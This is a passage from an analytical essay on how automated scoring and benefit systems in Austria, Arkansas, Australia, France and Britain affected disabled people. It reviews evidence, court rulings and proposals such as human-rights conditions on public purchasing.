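The agency's plan relied on an assumption about whom its programmes would help, which the model did not test. The model predicted who would find work, but to spend money well, AMS needed to know whose chances a programme would improve, and by how much. For example, a course might raise one person's chance of a job from 80 to 82 per cent and another's from 20 to 30 per cent. The course helps the second person more, even though the first is still far more likely to find work.

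Eppel and colleagues checked the assumption against the agency's own programmes. They used records of people who entered a programme between 2014 and 2017 and matched each with up to four unemployed people who did not enter one in the same month. They matched people on factors including health, education, local conditions and 15 years of work history, then compared how many in each group had unsubsidised jobs. Their main results cover three years of follow-up for people who entered between 2014 and 2016, though they followed the earliest entrants for five years. The table shows the difference each programme made, in percentage points.

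| Programme | Middle group | Low group |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary jobs in public and non-profit bodies | +4.4 | +5.6 |
| Wage subsidies, compared with unemployed people in general | +18.3 | +23.9 |
| Wage subsidies, compared with people who took an unsubsidised job that month | +1.0 | 0.0 |
| Subsidies for courses on the open market | +5.7 | +6.5 |
| Training commissioned by AMS | +4.5 | +2.3 |

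The temporary jobs helped the low group more than the middle group, though low-group participants were still much less likely to have regular work afterwards. After three years, 24 per cent of low-group participants had regular work, compared with 18.4 per cent of comparable people who did not take part. In the middle group, the figures were 43.1 and 38.7 per cent.

Wage subsidies, which pay part of a new employee's wages, are harder to assess because some employers would have hired the person anyway. The low group gained far more than the middle group if the subsidy created every job, but if it created none, the low group gained nothing and the middle group very little. An earlier Austrian study estimated that about half the jobs would have existed anyway. The midpoint of the two estimates is a gain of about 12 points for the low group and 10 for the middle group. On these figures, the low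 group gained more unless the subsidy created fewer than about 15 per cent of the jobs, assuming that share is the same in both groups.

Training is a partial exception. The courses that AMS commissioned raised employment by twice as many percentage points in the middle group as in the low group, so moving places to the middle group might have brought some gain. But the low group started from a much lower level, and relative to each group's starting point the effect was about the same (10.8 per cent against 9.9 per cent). Subsidies for courses that people chose on the open market helped the low group slightly more.

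Eppel and colleagues had to approximate the agency's groups, using cut-offs of 55 and 30 per cent instead of 66 and 25. Matching cannot rule out differences that the records do not capture, such as motivation. The figures show the effect per participant rather than per euro, and they do not cover the cheaper counselling that AMS wanted to offer instead. If that counselling worked as well as the programmes it replaced, the low group might have lost little. But AMS had justified the shift by saying that costly programmes did little for people with poor prospects, and the evidence on wage subsidies and temporary jobs suggests otherwise.

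Eppel and colleagues found that people with health restrictions rarely took part in training but often used the two employment programmes, especially the temporary jobs. The plan would have moved money away from the support that disabled clients used most and that worked best for people with low scores.

A better system might predict how each programme would affect each client. Eppel and colleagues cite a Swiss study in which advisers' choices produced about the same employment rates as random assignment, while rules based on estimated effects did significantly better. Such rules would need good data on how programmes had worked for disabled people, and a single yes/no entry for health would be a poor basis for estimating those effects.

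### The "harsh reality" defence

AMS argued that the scores captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market. On this view, the scores reflected discrimination by employers but did not add to it. If employers hire fewer disabled people, a realistic forecast has to be lower for them, and an agency that ignores this will misjudge what help they need. AMS also said its advisers' own assessments had been more negative than the software's.

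This is a fairly strong defence of the forecast. A model that ignored impairment would have overestimated some disabled people's chances and might have placed them in the high group, where they would have got little help. But AMS still had to decide how to use the forecast, and it could have treated the same low score as a reason to give a person more support, as employment services elsewhere do.

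Allhutter and colleagues answer that the plan would have further disadvantaged people because of their past disadvantage. People whom employers had rejected would get lower scores and therefore less support, making it harder for them to find work. The agency would then feed those results into the next version of the model, and the low scores would seem to have been right. They accept that advisers could interrupt this cycle by departing from the score. The system never went into full use, so the cycle also remains a prediction.

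They also dispute that the model simply described reality. AMS chose the periods and cut-offs, and it reduced health to a yes/no entry. It could lawfully collect data on how employers recruit but used none in the model, so a low chance of finding work seemed to be due to the job seeker. Like the records behind hiring software, its data did not show how a person might have fared with a reasonable accommodation.

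### The court cases

On 16 August 2020, Austria's data protection authority banned the data processing behind the scores from 1 January 2021 unless AMS had a suitable legal basis by then. It argued that the law did not clearly authorise this kind of profiling and that the scores amounted to automated decisions, which article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts. AMS rules left the final decision to advisers, but the authority thought some might simply adopt the score, especially since consultations were short.

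AMS appealed, and the Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban in December 2020. The authority took the case to the Supreme Administrative Court, which set that judgment aside on 21 December 2023. The higher court accepted that existing law allowed AMS to use the data, including health data, to assess job prospects. It saw a substantial public interest in helping people into work and noted that AMS used health information only about conditions that limited the work a person could do.

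That left the question of whether the AMAS score was an automated decision. Two weeks earlier, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice had ruled that a score can be an automated decision if a later decision depends heavily on it. The lower court therefore had to establish how far the AMAS score would determine what advisers did. This is close to Quinn's test for automated decision-making.

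On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for AMS. According to PPC Land's report on the judgment, advisers had to interview each client before deciding on an assessment, were trained in what the model left out, and could correct the score without the software changing it back. AMS also monitored whether advisers were routinely accepting the scores, and each office had an ombudsman for complaints. The court found no sign that advisers would still treat the score as decisive despite these measures.

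The court's finding rests more on the safeguards than on evidence of how advisers behaved under the pressure of a national system. A large experiment in Swiss employment offices, cited by Eppel and colleagues, gives the finding some support, because access to a statistical support system did not significantly change what advisers did. If Austrian advisers had behaved the same way, the score would have been less dangerous than the authority feared, but it would also have helped AMS less than the agency hoped.

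The court asked whether a human being made the decision, and did not decide whether the system discriminated against disabled people. An adviser who makes the decision entirely on their own can still give a disabled client less support.

The ruling did not bring the system back. In The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool*, the head of AMS, Johannes Kopf, says that the ban also covered storing the data, so in autumn 2020 the agency had to delete everything it had developed for AMAS, at a loss of about €2.5 million. He says that AMS will not revive the system because too much time has passed and today one would probably use AI instead of regression. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), an entry in an EU agency's database, says that the decision supports the "continued use" of AMAS, which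 is correct only in the sense that the law would allow it.

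## How automated systems cut benefits and care

Quinn discusses social protection in two short passages. The first says that AI has sometimes become a gatekeeper for benefits, and that biased data and discriminatory algorithms can restrict eligibility for payments such as unemployment assistance. The second warns that governments may use AI without transparency to decide on help with disability-related expenses. He refers to "research" but cites none and names no system, although courts in Arkansas and Australia had already ruled against automated systems when he wrote. Those cases, and the French and British ones below, come from other sources. They support his concern about benefits, but biased data explain less of the harm than he suggests.

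### Home care in Arkansas

Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays for attendants who help disabled people in Arkansas wash, dress and eat. Nurses used to set each person's hours by their own judgement. In January 2016 the state's Department of Human Services began using a formula called Resource Utilization Groups. An assessor still asked each person a long list of questions, but software used the answers to place the person in a group, which determined their hours.

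According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court ordered information*, the department made the change because federal officials had approved its home-care programme, ARChoices, on the understanding that it would allocate hours with an objective tool. Nurses' judgements vary, so two people with the same needs could have received different amounts of care.

The people who sued in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017) alleged that the formula had cut their hours of care by 43 per cent on average, according to a summary of the Arkansas Supreme Court's decision. Colin Lecher, who investigated the system for The Verge in 2018, described a woman with cerebral palsy whose care fell from 56 hours a week to 32, also a cut of about 43 per cent. The average covers only the people who sued, so it may not be typical of the programme's roughly 8,000 recipients.

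Some of the cuts were mistakes. Lecher reported that the software did not code cerebral palsy properly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few. The vendor had also installed a version of the formula that left out diabetes. These errors emerged only after Legal Aid of Arkansas took the state to court. Assessors could also record misleading answers. One wrote that an amputee had no foot problems because his foot was missing.

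Seven recipients sued in January 2017 over how the department had adopted the formula. The case is named for Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, as Judge D.P. Marshall noted in an earlier federal case. The state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order for the recipients that November. In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen ruled that the department had not given the public adequate notice, and barred it from using the formula until it adopted proper rules, according to the Associated Press (2018).

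The department responded within days with an emergency rule that let it keep using the formula. Griffen suspended the rule and held the department in contempt, but the Supreme Court overturned the contempt finding five to two, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Justices overturn contempt of court order*. The state could not go back to the old method either. A federal official wrote in an email, quoted in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*, that Medicaid "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". In 2019 the department replaced the formula with a different standardised assessment.

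Griffen's ruling was about procedure, so a state could lawfully adopt an equally harsh formula after giving proper notice. Still, if the department had published its formula and invited comments, people with cerebral palsy or their doctors might have spotted the errors before anyone lost care.

### Australia's Robodebt

The Australian scheme known as Robodebt calculated welfare debts without machine learning. From 2015 the Department of Human Services compared the income that benefit recipients had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the figures seemed to conflict, it asked the person to explain, often through a website. When someone did not reply or could not produce old payslips, the system spread the annual income evenly over the period and calculated a debt from the average.

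Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights off benefit and nothing in the 13 fortnights when she claims. The system averages her A$13,000 income over the year's 26 fortnights, so it counts A$500 of earnings in each fortnight when she correctly reported none. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified rule), the system calculates that she was overpaid A$200 in each of those 13 fortnights and demands A$2,600 that she does not owe.

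The method works for people with steady earnings but fails for those with irregular work. These probably include many people with fluctuating conditions, who claim benefits only when they are too unwell to work.

In November 2019, the Australian government conceded in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, a former student, that average income alone could not prove her debt. In 2021, the court approved a settlement, and Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

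A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and found that officials had received advice in 2014 that the plan would need a change in the law. It heard from two mothers whose sons had taken their own lives after the department pursued them for debts.

The Commission discussed disabled people mainly as part of a wider group of vulnerable recipients, so its report is better evidence of how the scheme could harm disabled people than of how many it harmed. The department could exempt people whose files carried a vulnerability flag, but this protected only people whose difficulties staff had recorded. The Commission recommended that compliance checks take account of people's capacity to respond, and that the agency offer contact by telephone and in person as well as online.

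### Risk scores in France

France's family benefits agency, the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF), pays benefits to 13.8 million households. Since 2010 it has given each household a risk score between 0 and 1, which helps determine whom the agency investigates. The score does not itself reduce benefits, but an investigation can lead to a demand for repayment.

The model is a logistic regression, like the published Austrian equation. CNAF built it from the results of random checks, looking for traits associated with overpayments of more than €600 over six months. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Le Monde obtained the code used from 2014 to 2020. Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine* gives an average score of 0.66 for a person who works while receiving disability benefits and 0.33 for a family with a stable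 income. Most of the people the agency flagged scored at least 0.6. In *CAF*, the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net also found that working while receiving the disabled adults' allowance was among the factors that most affected the score.

These averages come from invented profiles in which Lighthouse Reports fixed a few traits and varied the rest, without knowing which combinations are common among real people. Actual disabled workers may therefore score higher or lower on average. But the direction is clear, and there is a plausible reason for it. The allowance depends on income, so a recipient who works has more earnings to report and more chances to make a mistake.

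Investigators may visit unannounced, question neighbours, go through bank records and count toothbrushes to work out how many people live in a home. Of more than 700,000 investigations that the model prompted from 2019, 35 per cent ended with the household repaying money and 17 per cent with a finding that CNAF owed the household money.

#### CNAF's defence

CNAF says that its staff decide whom to check. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en réplique*, the claimants' reply in a lawsuit against CNAF, quotes CNAF figures that give this some support. CNAF had not checked 37 per cent of people with scores above 0.9 within a year. But the chance of a check rose from 28 per cent for scores between 0.6 and 0.7 to 63 per cent for the highest scores. Staff see the files in order of score and check almost all of the top 1 per cent, according to the minutes of an ethics working group, CNAF's *Réunion du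 4 novembre 2025 d’un groupe de travail du comité d’éthique* (2025). A CNAF-commissioned study by the sociologist Vincent Dubois found that investigators tended to take a file's selection as a sign of fraud. The score may therefore influence the investigation as well as the decision to open one.

CNAF also argues that targeting works, saying that checks prompted by the score made up 6 per cent of its documentary and on-site checks but found almost 25 per cent of overpayments. In the lawsuit's original claim, published in English by Amnesty International (2024), the organisations reply that this figure combines documentary checks with on-site checks, which find more money whatever prompts them. They add that the score prompts a larger share of on-site checks than of documentary ones. By the claim's 2021 figures, on-site checks prompted by the score recovered about €1,600 each, compared with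 about €3,700 for other on-site checks.

The score may still be useful. Other on-site checks can start from a tip-off or an inconsistency in the file, and CNAF does not have such leads for every household. Among documentary checks, those prompted by the score recovered about €460 each, against roughly €100 for the rest. A better test would compare checks prompted by the score with random checks on the same kind of household, and count the needless investigations in each group.

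#### The 2026 model

CNAF introduced a new model in January 2026 and published its code, after years of refusing to release the version in use. According to CNAF's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), the model leaves out nationality, gender, address and behavioural data such as how often someone logs in. The agency says it cannot leave out a household's economic situation, because many of its benefits depend on income.

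The published list of variables includes total benefits and the activity bonus, a top-up for people in low-paid work, but not the disabled adults' allowance. A disabled worker may receive both the allowance and the bonus. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026) gives the weights. In the part of the model for recent periods, benefits of €200 to €1,400 a month multiply the odds of a large overpayment by 1.8, and a bonus above €250 multiplies them by 2.6. Together they multiply the odds by about 4.7, which would raise a 10 per cent risk to 34 per cent. The model could therefore still pick out disabled workers through proxies, though only CNAF's results can show whether it does.

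CNAF has released little on this. In its internal figures for 2024, quoted in the lawsuit, families receiving an allowance for a disabled child were 3.1 per cent of recipients but 5.9 per cent of those checked because of their score. Much of that gap may arise because households with children were checked more often in general, making up 48 per cent of recipients and 73 per cent of checks. Among households with children, families receiving the allowance were about 6.5 per cent of recipients and 8 per cent of checks. That remaining gap is much smaller than the one for single parents, who were 16 per cent of recipients and 49 per cent of checks.

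The claimants' briefs contain no equivalent figure for the disabled adults' allowance. In November 2025, CNAF's ethics working group said the agency should repeat its single-parent analysis for disability. So CNAF had used the model for 15 years without completing the most relevant test. If disabled workers receive more overpayments, CNAF could say that it investigates them only because their risk is higher. It would then have to explain why it investigates them instead of making the rules easier to follow.

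In October 2024, fifteen organisations, including the disability association APF France handicap, asked France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, to end CNAF's scoring. Ten more intervened in support in November 2025, and the case was still pending in January 2026, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). In October 2025, France's rights ombudsman concluded that CNAF had not shown that its extra checks on protected groups were necessary and appropriate, or that the system was free of indirect discrimination.

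### Britain's Universal Credit model

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning to flag suspicious applications for Universal Credit advances. These are loans to new claimants waiting for their first payment of the main working-age benefit. In December 2024 the Guardian reported that the department's analysis of the model that February had found statistically significant disparities in its results by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, had obtained the analysis.

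DWP blacked out the details, so outsiders could not tell how large the disability gap was. When a system handles very many claims, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. The department said the analysis raised no immediate concerns about discrimination and that a member of staff always makes the final decision. This may prevent a wrongful refusal, but claimants still have to wait for the decision, and people ask for an advance because they need money quickly.

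DWP had also told Parliament in January 2024 that its systems "do have biases in" and that "you have to bias to catch fraudsters", as quoted in Privacy International's *UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities calls on the UK*. Any targeting singles out some cases over others. The test for discrimination is whether the model flags innocent disabled claimants at a higher rate than other innocent claimants, and the department could publish both rates without telling fraudsters which traits to hide.

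In a 2024 follow-up to an earlier inquiry into Britain, the UN's disability committee expressed concern that AI tools in social security could have inherent biases and lead to punitive measures. It called on Britain to add safeguards and review mechanisms against encoded bias to a data protection bill then before Parliament. That bill, which would have relaxed the limits on automated decisions, lapsed at the 2024 election, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed them in a similar way.

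The Act lets people contest significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement, and keeps tighter limits on those that use health data. It does not require the bias testing that would address the Committee's concern. DWP can also argue that the safeguards do not apply to its model, because staff make the final decision.

### Where the harm came from

More representative training data would not have fixed Robodebt or the Arkansas system, though biased training data is the first of the four causes of harm that Quinn identifies. Robodebt was not trained on past cases. It applied an unlawful rule and reversed the burden of proof by making people disprove debts that the government had not established. In Arkansas, the known errors were in the software and the assessors' answers, and the court objected to the lack of notice.

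In France, CNAF used random checks, so its data may represent recipients fairly well, but the model could still have learned accurately that people with complicated benefits make more errors. Biased data is most plausible in Britain, where the model may have learned from past investigations, but the redactions make this impossible to check.

Quinn's other three causes fit these cases better. Secrecy delayed the discovery of faults in Arkansas and kept outsiders from examining the French model. Nurses in Arkansas could no longer add hours for an unusual need, which is close to what Quinn means by automation short-circuiting reasonable accommodation. A Robodebt recipient with a mental illness might have needed more time, or help finding payslips. All these countries had remedies, but they were slow, and people in Arkansas and Australia lost care or money for years.

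A fairer burden of proof can help. French law requires a defendant to justify its conduct once a claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination. CNAF disputes that this rule applies when organisations sue without an identified victim, but its own ethics working group said the agency must show that its models do not discriminate. Robodebt put the burden of proof on individuals, who were much less able to meet it.

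Quinn's definition of automated decision-making, which covers output that a person accepts uncritically, is broader than his account of the causes of harm. It covers the Arkansas decisions on care hours and many Robodebt debts, whether or not the system used machine learning. It also fits CNAF's decisions to check the people with the highest scores, though it fits decisions about lower scores less clearly. However, Quinn refers to machines "powered by artificial intelligence", so a government could argue that Robodebt's averaging was only arithmetic. Dropping that condition would be better, because a false debt does the same damage however the computer calculated it.

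### Human rights as a condition of purchase

Quinn recommends that states buy only AI systems that comply with human rights. He bases this on article 4 of the Convention, which requires public authorities to comply with it. The proposal is practical because a government is often a large customer and can refuse to buy. A contract could require the vendor to hand over test results, allow outside audits and correct errors by a deadline. In Arkansas, testing the system on sample cases of common conditions before accepting it would probably have exposed the cerebral palsy and diabetes errors.

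A purchasing rule would not cover systems that governments create themselves. CNAF's own statisticians worked on its model, and Australian officials chose income averaging as a policy. A product can also meet the rule when it is bought but do harm later, when an agency changes a threshold or uses a score for a new purpose. Austria's employment agency, for example, could have used the same low score to give a client more help or less.

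Quinn does not say what "human rights-compliant" would mean in a purchasing contract or who would certify it, so a vendor could satisfy the condition with a general promise. A stronger rule would apply whenever a public body starts using a system or substantially changes it, whoever built it. The body would have to identify its legal authority, publish the rules, test how the system affects disabled people and give individual reasons for a cut. It would also have to keep paying the benefit, or hold off collecting the debt, until any appeal is over. The EU AI Act comes closer to this than a purchasing condition does, because it requires public authorities to assess high-risk systems before first using them. However, a simple averaging rule like Robodebt's might fall outside the Act's definition of AI.
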